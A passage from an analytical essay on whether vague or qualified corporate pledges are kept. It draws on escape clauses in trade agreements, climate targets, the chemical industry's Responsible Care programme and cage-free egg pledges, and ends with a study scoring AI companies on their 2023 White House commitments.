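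The best rule can be more complicated than Amador and colleagues thought. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of their results and showed that the best rule can include "money-burning", a loss that benefits nobody. For example, the rule might let a person spend more now if they also forfeit some money. Someone with an urgent need would accept the loss, but someone with an ordinary need who was only tempted might not.

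### Why an exception should cost something

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time, unlike a saver whose money is locked in an account until retirement. In this respect the company is more like a government in a trade agreement. Most trade agreements contain an escape clause that lets a government temporarily raise tariffs again when imports hurt a domestic industry. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked when governments would want these clauses and what makes them work.

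In their model, two governments promise each other low tariffs without knowing how much pressure their industries will put on them later. A government would gain *B* by raising its tariffs in a given year, and using the escape clause costs *k*. If *k* is higher than a threshold *K*, a government would rather leave the agreement for good than pay.

- If *B* is less than *k*, the government keeps its tariffs low.
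- If *B* is at least *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it pays, raises its tariffs for a time and then returns to the agreement.
- If both *B* and *k* are greater than *K*, it breaks the agreement and cooperation ends.

If the penalty for using the clause is too small, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, nobody uses the clause, and eventually one government comes under enough pressure to end the agreement. With a moderate penalty, a government can give way to exceptional pressure and keep its reputation, because accepting the penalty shows that it intends to comply in future. Nobody has to enforce the penalty, as long as the other side can tell whether the government accepted it.

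Rosendorff and Milner argue that these clauses also make agreements easier to reach, because governments concede more when they know they can take back some of their concessions. This is a reason to accept a qualified promise as well as to offer one.

The history of trade agreements broadly fits the theory. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that came before the World Trade Organization, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or accept retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping rules, a less burdensome way to protect an industry, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. The burden of compensation or retaliation may not explain the whole difference, since the escape clause also required stronger proof of injury. But negotiators seem to have believed that it mattered, because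 they later banned retaliation for the first three years to encourage governments to use the clause.

A vague exception can have the same effect as one that carries little penalty for using it. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency if it was in "fundamental disequilibrium", but economists could not agree on what that meant. According to Rosendorff and Milner, countries invoked the exception frequently, which limited how much they cooperated.

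An AI company could require itself to pay for using its own exceptions. Larkspur might promise to publish its test results and pay $50 million to an independent research fund before using its competitor clause. It would then have a reason to use the clause only under severe pressure, and outsiders would know when it had. The trade theory does not fully apply here, because governments tolerate each other's exceptions knowing they may need the same ones themselves, while members of the public exposed to the risks of Larkspur's model get no such exception in return.

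### A worked example

Suppose a company may have to pause a dangerous model. Its loss from pausing is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, and it learns the amount only after signing the promise. Breaking the promise causes a loss of 40 through damage to its reputation. The company always chooses the option with the smallest loss.

If the promise is flat, the company pauses whenever pausing costs less than 40, which happens 40% of the time. These pauses cost it 20 on average. Otherwise, it breaks the promise and loses 40. The expected cost of the promise is therefore 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 32.

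If the promise has an escape clause that costs 25 to use, the company pauses only when pausing costs less than 25, and otherwise uses the clause. It never breaks the promise, because using the clause is always cheaper. The expected cost is 0.25 × 12.5 + 0.75 × 25, or about 21.9. If the clause is free, the company always uses it, and the promise costs nothing.

| Promise | How often the company pauses | How often it keeps its word | Expected cost to the company |
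|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40% | 40% | 32 |
| Escape clause costing 25 | 25% | 100% | 21.9 |
| Free escape clause | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Compliance rises from 40% to 100% as the company pauses less. Counting broken promises would therefore make the free escape clause look better than the flat promise, even though that clause never leads to a pause.

Yet a qualified promise can be better than the realistic alternative, which may be no promise at all. Suppose signing is worth 25 to the company in goodwill and new customers. It will refuse the flat promise, which costs 32, and without a promise it will never pause. But it will sign the promise with the costly escape clause and pause a quarter of the time. The most expensive clause it would accept costs about 29 to invoke and would lead it to pause 29% of the time.

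This argument for the clause fails if the company would have signed the flat promise anyway. If signing were worth 35, the clause's only effect would be to reduce the pauses from 40% to 25%. The company also likes the free clause best, because it gets the full 25 for nothing. It will choose the costly clause only if governments or customers can tell the two apart and refuse to reward the free one.

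The example also assumes that a breach costs the company 40 whatever the wording. People may be angrier when a company breaks a flat promise. If a breach then costs 60, the flat promise leads to a pause 60% of the time, but its expected cost rises to 42 and the company is even less willing to sign. People may instead expect companies to break flat promises and hardly react when they do. If a breach costs only 20, the company will sign the flat promise but pause only 20% of the time, less often than with the escape clause.

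Two other assumptions in the example favour the company. It assumes that outsiders always know whether the company paused, used the clause or broke its promise, but with AI developers they often don't. It also treats all pauses as equally valuable, although the company pauses only when doing so costs it little money. If the most profitable models are also the most dangerous, the escape clause lets the company skip the pauses that matter most.

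### Easy promises are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has cut none. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras with less practice may have chosen easier music.

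Downs and colleagues told the story in reply to scholars who had found that governments usually comply with treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Governments choose which treaties to sign, just as orchestras choose what to play, and may choose ones that require little of them. To judge a compliance rate, we therefore need to know the treaty's depth, which is how far it requires governments to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Depth is closely related to force, but a deep promise can have little force if the company breaks it.

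Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. As the agreed cut gets larger, each country's gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a cut of 5%, each country must threaten to return to high tariffs for two periods. Even the threat of returning to them forever sustains a cut of only about 37%.

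Some treaties fit this pattern. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, and two economists whom Downs and colleagues cite concluded that the treaty codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its signatories, who violated it far more often. One Japanese battleship was 95% heavier than Japan had announced.

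Compliance with a demanding rule can also be high if breaking the rule is visible and expensive. For more than 20 years, tanker operators ignored international limits on dumping oil at sea and discharged three to 30 times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which would cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, but it is hard to catch a ship dumping oil in mid-ocean.

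Downs and colleagues acknowledged that depth, like force, is difficult to measure. They also found deep agreements that had no enforcement provisions, such as the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, although the collapse of the Soviet Union might have led to many of those cuts anyway. They accepted that showing how compliance figures can mislead does not prove that penalties are necessary.

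Downs and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation of weak penalties in trade agreements. Political leaders know that an industry will sometimes reward them well for protecting it, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the reward is large. Rosendorff and Milner see moderate penalties as necessary for a stable agreement, while Downs and colleagues think they mainly serve the leaders, at the expense of consumers. The executives who write a safety framework could have either motive, and the wording of the framework would be the same.

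### Can a promise change what a company would do?

The argument about depth and the worked example both assume that a company's wishes and costs are fixed when it signs. Some researchers who study corporate social responsibility (CSR), companies' voluntary social and environmental work, disagree. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between words and conduct is not necessarily bad, because the words can lead a company to improve even if it never fully lives up to them. In *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, Penttilä counts ideals and goals that an organisation cannot yet live up to among such aspirations.

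A public promise could change how a company behaves. Once Larkspur announces that it will pause dangerous models, its safety staff can cite the announcement when they ask for a budget, and journalists can ask what the company has done about it. According to Emerald Publishing, Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, who told her that public statements prompt action inside a company and make it accountable to outsiders. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". But her interviewees had a professional interest in believing this, and they could not know what their companies would have done without the statements.

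If they are right, the numbers in the worked example change. Suppose that making the promise leads the company to prepare for a pause by lining up other products and warning its customers, which reduces the highest possible cost of a pause from 100 to 50. The company would then keep a flat promise 80% of the time, at an expected cost of 24. Since signing is worth 25, it would now accept the promise it had refused.

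If using the escape clause had no downside, preparing for a pause would not help on its own, because even an easy pause would be harder on the company than using the clause. Talk could still help by making the clause embarrassing to use. That depends on employees and outsiders caring enough to object, and on the company having said something definite enough for them to quote. They can quote "we will pause" more easily than "we will take appropriate measures".

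Aspirational talk can also have the opposite effect. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk (2020)* argues that managers who use it attract scrutiny from their own staff. If they keep repeating the message while the company's practice contradicts it, the tension grows and people eventually disengage. To avoid this, managers have to start talking in a way that leaves room for open disagreement. The paper is theoretical, but it suggests that when an AI company states a goal it cannot yet meet, it matters whether its employees can say publicly that it is falling short.

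## Do vague corporate pledges in other fields get broken more often?

Companies outside AI have made thousands of voluntary promises about carbon emissions, pollution and farm animals, and many of the deadlines have now passed. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, so these other promises provide a larger sample for testing whether vaguely worded pledges are broken more often.

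The best test would compare similar companies that made the same promise, some in firm words and some in vague ones, and check which of them kept it. The existing studies each do part of this. Some researchers measured how vague the wording was, some measured how ambitious the target was, and others measured only the outcome.

### Vague wording and carbon emissions

The most direct evidence on wording comes from annual reports. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, searched 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 for climate commitments. The companies were all in the MSCI World index, which covers large and medium-sized firms in developed countries.

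There were too many reports to read by hand, so the researchers adapted ClimateBERT, a language model trained on writing about climate. They trained it further on passages that people had labeled as precise or imprecise commitments, so that it could label new ones. BMW's promise to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of its production network by 30% between 1990 and 2020 is precise because it specifies the emissions, the size of the cut and the date. Walmart once described "a long-term, aspirational goal" of running entirely on renewable energy, which has an amount but no date. "We are committed to reducing our footprint" gives neither an amount nor a date.

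Bingler and colleagues then measured "cheap talk" as the share of a company's commitments that were imprecise. If 15 of the 20 climate commitments in a company's report were imprecise, three quarters would count as cheap talk. This is a looser use of the term than Crawford and Sobel's, since a precise commitment costs no more to publish than a vague one.

Bingler and colleagues found that companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and a greater risk to their reputations. Companies used less cheap talk when investors pressed them directly about climate. Voluntary disclosure schemes, in which companies agree to report on climate in a common format, did not have the same effect.

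This is some evidence that vague wording is a warning sign. It is based on what companies did rather than whether they broke their promises, so it avoids the bias that breach counts have in favour of loosely worded pledges.

However, the measure, like the vagueness scores for privacy policies, can miss a precisely worded escape clause, so the study provides little evidence about competitor clauses or other clear conditions.

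### Precise targets that disappeared

A company that makes a precisely worded pledge may still break it, or not report what happened. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020, using reports they submitted to CDP, an organisation that collects corporate climate data. Each target had to run for more than three years and cover at least 80% of either the emissions from the company's own operations or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

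| Outcome | Meaning | Companies | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The company reported reaching its target | 633 (60.8%) | 48 |
| Failed | The company reported to the end and fell short | 88 (8.5%) | 3 |
| Disappeared | The company stopped reporting on the target before reaching it | 320 (30.7%) | 0 |

Fewer than one company in ten admitted missing its target, but that count leaves out the companies whose targets disappeared. Many of these companies still published their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could estimate how some of them had done. Among those that had promised to cut their total emissions, and not just their emissions per unit of output, 63% would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 companies, or 28% of the whole sample, would have fallen short, including those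 that admitted it.

Some disappearances were less suspicious. Companies sometimes replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and as a group the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that reported success. Finnair shows how hard these cases are to classify. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when the year arrived, and that Finnair had instead set targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. The new promises were larger, but nobody could check for years whether Finnair had met them. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

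Missing a target had almost no consequences for companies. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, the tone of press coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings did not generally fall either, although one agency marked down companies that had missed easy targets. By contrast, companies' press coverage and environmental ratings improved when they first announced their targets.

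The press relied heavily on what companies chose to reveal. Twelve companies, all successful, issued press releases about their results, and all twelve received coverage. Of the failed companies whose sustainability reports the researchers found, only a third admitted the failure there. The press covered three failed companies, all of which had admitted it in their reports. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did about 6% and 4% worse than expected around the time of the articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. These two cases are weak evidence that a company may suffer more for admitting a failure than for hiding one.

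Jiang and colleagues measured outcomes and ambition but not wording. Every target in their sample had a figure and a date, which excluded companies that only promised to "reduce their impact", so the study cannot show whether vague promises do worse. Even a target with a figure and a date can be vague. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that unclear terms in net zero pledges blur the line between cutting emissions and paying others to compensate for them, so two companies that promise net zero by 2050 can mean very different things.

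Climate targets have become much more common since 2020. In *Emission Impossible*, Jones (2026) reported that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed one in 2025, but warned that many of these targets were at risk. Net Zero Climate found that companies and governments seldom rolled back their pledges that year. In the earlier study, however, 320 companies' targets disappeared without any press coverage.

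### Do harder targets fail more often?

Jiang and colleagues found no link between the ambition of a carbon-cutting target and its failure, and Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) found that companies completed more of their harder carbon-cutting targets. If companies keep easy promises because they are easy, as Downs and colleagues warned about treaties, harder targets should have failed more often.

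These results are less surprising if companies choose their targets with some idea of what they can achieve. A company that already plans to close its coal plant can confidently promise a 40% cut, while one with no plan may miss a target of 5%. These studies measure ambition by the size of the promised cut, not by how far the company had to depart from its existing plans. The findings still count against the simple view that companies break promises mainly because they promised too much.

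### An industry code that required no particular result

Many chemical companies adopted the same loosely worded promise at the same time. The industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

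The association told members what to do without specifying the results they had to achieve. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide the amount. King and Lenox observed in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

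King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using reports of toxic emissions that factories had to file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of a substance with a one-pound limit for reporting spills counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a substance with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry:

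relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

If factories with 200 workers in one branch typically emitted 50 weighted units, one that emitted 65 was 15 units dirtier than expected. King and Lenox converted these differences to a common scale and tracked whether each company improved from year to year.

Members were already dirtier than comparable companies, and they improved more slowly than the rest of their industry. The second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they advised caution about saying that the programme made members worse. But they found no sign that it made members better. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress even if the programme had caused none of it.

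There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may also have reduced accidents or made workers safer, which the emissions data did not cover. King and Lenox suggest that it might also have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them.

The study measures outcomes, but it cannot isolate the effect of the wording because all members had the same text. The programme combined a vague standard with self-assessment and no penalties, and any of the three could explain the disappointing result. King and Lenox mostly blame the lack of penalties. They contrast the programme with one run by American nuclear power companies through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave its own findings about a member to the government regulator, and in one of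 those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so penalties may not account for the whole difference.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when companies keep a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. The results suggest that a company's record and monitoring by regulators both help predict whether it will keep its promise, but the study did not compare firm and loose wording.

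### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare campaigners have persuaded more than 2,700 companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by a stated year. These pledges resemble AI commitments more than emissions targets do, because companies often made them under public pressure and sometimes attached conditions.

Walmart's cage-free egg pledge is the clearest example of a qualified one. The company called a cage-free supply by 2025 a "goal" that would depend on "available supply, affordability and customer demand". Šimčikas quoted this wording in *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* (2019) and doubted that Walmart would deliver, because too few customers were buying cage-free eggs. He also cited the economist Jayson Lusk, who had noticed that food companies often left themselves "wiggle room" in case demand fell short.

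The doubt about Walmart was justified. *Crunch time for cage-free*, published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy seven months before the end of 2025, reported that Walmart had been the first large company to back away from its pledge. Walmart blamed its customers and suppliers, much as the pledge's conditions had allowed. Other companies that had made firmer promises also failed to keep them.

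| Company | Promise | Qualifying words | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Cage-free eggs by 2025 | A "goal" that depended on supply, affordability and demand | Fell behind and blamed customers and suppliers |
| Sainsbury's | Higher welfare for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years of 2010 | None mentioned | Reached less than 20% in eight years, then dropped the promise |
| Woolworths | Cage-free eggs by 2018 | None mentioned | Quietly moved the date to 2025 |
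| Marriott | Cage-free eggs by 2015 | None mentioned | Missed the date, promised 2025 instead, then quietly removed its pledge to reach 100% |
| Smithfield | No individual gestation stalls for pregnant pigs on its own farms within about ten years of 2007 | "Gestation stall" left open to interpretation | Announced success, but kept pigs in individual stalls for the first weeks of pregnancy |

The table cannot show which kind of promise fails more often, because Šimčikas was looking for failures and most companies had kept their pledges. But it shows that companies got around plain promises too. Smithfield came close to reinterpreting its pledge by calling its remaining stalls "individual stalls". The Humane Society of the United States, which had campaigned against the stalls, gave the company only partial credit.

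Kroger used the same excuse as Walmart, though its pledge lacked Walmart's clause. According to Open Philanthropy, the supermarket chain had pledged to stop selling eggs from caged hens regardless of customer demand. When it fell behind, it said demand for cage-free eggs was growing only slowly. If a company can blame weak demand with or without such a clause, the clause may do little to help it get out of its pledge. The clause may still make falling short less embarrassing, and it lets the public know in advance which excuse to expect.

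### Conditions that a company can influence

A retailer has some control over all of Walmart's conditions, even though they look like facts about the outside world. Affordability is the clearest case. Open Philanthropy found that the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs at a Target shop in Chicago cost $4.69, which was $1.70 more than the cheapest eggs from caged hens. Producing them cost only about 19 cents more. In nearby Michigan, where the law bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, Target sold a dozen cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as eggs from caged hens in Chicago. Target had cited high prices as a reason for missing its pledge, although it set those prices itself.

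A company can influence demand by choosing which products to stock and how to label them. It has less control over supply, which depends on what all buyers do together. Producers need years to replace their cages, and Šimčikas reported estimates that the change would cost the American industry between $4 billion and more than $10 billion. If every buyer promises to switch only when there are enough cage-free eggs, producers have less reason to invest and there may never be enough, so a supply caveat can help cause the shortage that excuses the company.

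Some excuses had a real basis. Bird flu made ordinary eggs expensive for a time, but their price fell again and many customers went back to them. Producers who had expanded too early were left with cage-free eggs they could not sell. But US Foods and Chick-fil-A, which both blamed bird flu, had made little progress before it struck. The disease also reduced the supply of ordinary eggs by more than that of cage-free eggs. In a survey of large American producers, 49% expected no shortage of cage-free eggs that year or the next, and 48% expected only brief shortages.

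### Three very different success rates

The most widely quoted figure for cage-free pledges comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups. It found that companies had fulfilled 92% of pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

That figure leaves out the pledges due in 2025, which made up almost 40% of the total according to Food Turkey's *New data shows 89% of cage-free egg commitments are fulfilled* (2024). Open Philanthropy counted more than 1,400 companies that had carried out their pledges by mid-2025, about half of all those that had made one. Many of the rest still had time left, so they can't all be counted as failures.

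Counting hens instead of companies gives a different result. Šimčikas calculated in 2019 that about 72% of American laying hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet all their pledges. In mid-2025, 45% were. A reader who commented on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) pointed out that a count of companies can mislead because it gives a small café the same weight as a supermarket chain. If large buyers are more likely to fall behind, most of the promised change may not happen even if companies keep most of their pledges.

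Postponement can distort the rate further. If companies have 100 pledges due in the same year, they might keep 80, miss eight and postpone the other 12. Someone who counts only the pledges still due that year will find that companies kept 80 out of 88, or 91%.

Even so, the pledges seem to have achieved a good deal. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 13% to 45% in a decade, and Open Philanthropy estimates that 150 million fewer hens are in cages in America and Europe. Open Philanthropy funds campaigns for such pledges, so it has an interest in their success. It also acknowledges that bans in seven American states may explain most of the progress at the slowest companies. Still, a company that promised 100% and reached only 25% has spared far more hens than one that made no pledge.

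### Companies choose their own wording

Even if a study found that companies break vague pledges more often, it would be unclear whether the wording was to blame. Companies that expect to break a pledge may prefer to word it vaguely, which researchers call a selection problem.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are well prepared and keep their promises 90% of the time, while the other 100 are unprepared and keep theirs 40% of the time, regardless of how the promises are worded. Of the prepared companies, 80 choose firm wording and 20 choose vague wording. Those numbers are reversed for the unprepared companies.

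| Wording | Prepared companies that deliver | Unprepared companies that deliver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Vague | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50 of 100 |

The vague pledges fail two and a half times as often, although the wording doesn't affect whether any company delivers. An investor can still use the wording to predict which companies will deliver, but a government can't improve results by requiring firm wording from every company. The same 130 of the 200 companies would deliver, and the public would lose a useful clue about which ones to trust.

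Selection can also make qualified pledges look more reliable, reversing the totals in the table, if the prepared companies are the ones that state conditions. Bingler and colleagues' results fit with weaker performers choosing vaguer words, but they do not cover careful companies that state precise conditions.

Companies that make promises also differ from those that don't. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies that committed to cutting their emissions went on to cut them further, but those companies may have been planning the cuts already. Jiang and colleagues note that companies with 2020 targets were worth more and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, and that companies that set targets later tended to have worse records. They suggest that the later companies may have noticed that there was no penalty for missing a target. In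 the chemical industry, dirtier companies were more likely to join its voluntary program.

Comparing each company with itself over time, as King and Lenox did in their more cautious analysis, can reduce the problem. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as better-run factories. But it works only if enough companies join or leave the program during the study, and few joined or left Responsible Care after it began.

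A better test would use wording that changed for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. Animal welfare campaigners may have created something like this. Abraham Rowe of the campaign group Mercy For Animals told Šimčikas that the group had largely stopped accepting pledges that fell short of its full demands. Researchers could compare pledges made before and after such a change, though they would have to account for companies that refused to sign the stricter version.

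### Monitoring and deadlines

The evidence that monitoring helps is stronger than the evidence on wording, though both are mostly correlational. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, companies that received more press coverage about their emissions were more likely to achieve their targets and less likely to let them disappear, as were companies in countries with a freer press. The chemical and clean air studies also suggest that monitoring helps.

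Pressure can also lead companies to drop targets quietly. Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it in public. Requiring companies to report their emissions is therefore not enough unless someone also keeps a record of their promises.

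EggTrack, a project of the charity Compassion in World Farming, keeps such a list for eggs. According to its 2018 European report, companies said they had met 74 of the 76 pledges that had come due. In America, only 27% of the companies it followed reported any progress. When Šimčikas posted his essay online and was asked about the difference, he recalled hearing that European companies tend to promise only what they already have a plan to do, but he did not know whether this was true. If it is, selection also explains some of Europe's success.

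A pledge without a deadline can stay open indefinitely, because observers have no set date on which to check whether it was kept. Šimčikas cites a report by the environmental group Forest Trends on 760 corporate promises to avoid deforestation. Of these, 151 were dormant, meaning that the company had reported no progress and either the target date had passed or the promise was several years old and had never had one.

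But some deadlines may be unrealistic, because companies often accept a date under campaign pressure or because others have used it, as Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains. Marriott agreed to its 2025 date after one day of campaigning. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their cage-free pledges, so a company that promised to do it in two years was probably going to be late, even if it was sincere.

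Independent checks also seem to help. Some years after the chemical study, King concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to verify compliance and are backed by either campaigners or the threat of regulation. He added that a government report credited his research with helping Responsible Care to improve.

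### What carries over to AI

AI developers also win praise when they make a promise, so they have the same reason to announce more than they deliver. They receive much more press attention than most of the companies in these studies, so a missed commitment is more likely to be noticed. But that attention may do the most harm to the developer that admits a failure. If Larkspur, the invented developer, publicly reports that it skipped a safety test, and a rival skips the same test without disclosing it, journalists have a story only about Larkspur.

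The lesson about conditions applies quite directly, because whether a safeguard is "feasible" depends partly on how much developers have spent inventing it, just as the supply of cage-free eggs depends on what supermarkets order. A feasibility caveat is more convincing when the company also promises to spend a stated amount on making the safeguard possible. Short and Toffel's finding about threats is also relevant, because some AI companies made their recent promises under government pressure. The parallel is only suggestive, since a factory's promise to police its own emissions differs from a developer's promise to let officials test a model.

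The statistical methods don't transfer well to AI commitments. A dozen developers are too few for the kind of analysis Jiang and colleagues did with 1,041 companies, and safety has no agreed unit comparable to a tonne of carbon or a cage-free hen. Most emissions and egg pledges also come due on a publicly known date, whereas a promise to pause comes due only when a model becomes dangerous enough, and the developer itself usually decides whether that has happened.

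Partial success is worth less in some AI cases than it is for cage-free egg pledges. A supermarket that misses its deadline by three years can still go cage-free, and any progress it makes before then spares some hens. A developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model cannot get them back, and keeping the promise for its next model does not undo the harm. A 90% success rate would be an excellent result for egg campaigners, but with the most dangerous models the 10% of failures could matter more than all the successes.

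## Have AI companies kept their commitments, and does wording explain which ones?

By the end of 2024, the companies behind the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence of doing about half of what they promised. The heavily qualified promises scored no worse than the plainer ones. Both results come from one study of what companies disclosed, so a low score could mean either that a company broke a promise or that it didn't disclose how it kept it.

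### Turning loose promises into testable ones

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The full text of the commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sets no test for whether a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 short excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it.

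Some excerpts were too vague to judge without further rules. For example, the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a product. Only Google and Inflection passed the test for this excerpt, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

For the vaguest excerpts, Wang and colleagues accepted any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the promise. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

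Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, giving 480 answers each, and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Two people answering at random with the same overall share of yeses would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion and said the ambiguous wording of the commitments was a main source of them.

Wang and colleagues scored a yes only if the company itself had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a no could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had disclosed too little. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, but received no credit for them because nothing it published showed that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

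Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had mostly not promised to publish this evidence. But that is a weaker excuse for a low score on red-teaming, because in the full text the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures publicly.

### Which companies scored well

The best figure for the companies' average score is 53.3%, which Wang and colleagues give in the results of both the published paper and a longer online version. It matches the 256 points that the companies earned out of 480. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 52% in the summary on the conference's website, 53% in the longer version and 54% in the published paper's summary. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

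The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The later group had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing. Studies of carbon targets have the same selection problem.

The kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed. Inflection signed in July but scored 37%. The other six July signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten companies outside the Forum. Forum members may have done more to meet their commitments, but as large developers they may also just have published more about their models.

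The two groups also signed slightly different texts. In July, promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The change mattered for a company like Salesforce, whose next model might be its best yet and still be far behind OpenAI's. The September group scored lower despite its broader promise, but this is weak evidence of the effect of wording, because the groups differed in many other ways and Wang and colleagues scored each company on its leading model whichever definition it had signed.

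Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%. Eleven received nothing, and the other five earned a total of eight points, out of a possible 48 for all sixteen. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 23%, because its detailed tables give Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, full marks by default. A similar rule raised the score for labelling AI-generated content to 92%, since companies whose models produce no images or audio automatically received full marks. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

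It is hard to know how worrying the 17% is, because describing defences in detail may help someone get past them, so the most careful companies might say the least. But at least one company had disclosed each of the three security measures on the list, and Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably reveal something similar without harm.

A high score does not prove that a commitment changed what a company did. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. All 16 also described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, since outsiders cannot tell from the scores.

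### Do the more qualified promises score lower?

Wang and colleagues call for more precise commitments, but they did not test whether companies were worse at keeping the vaguer ones, and apparently no other published study has either. Their scores allow a rough test, because the full text of the commitments contains many more qualifying words than the White House fact sheet released with it. In the fact sheet, for example, companies commit to sharing information about risks, while in the full text they commit only to "work toward" sharing it.

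The table lists the phrases in each commitment that narrow the duty or leave its level unspecified. The scores for labelling and for protecting model weights exclude the marks that companies received by default.

| Commitment | Qualifying words | Number of phrases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
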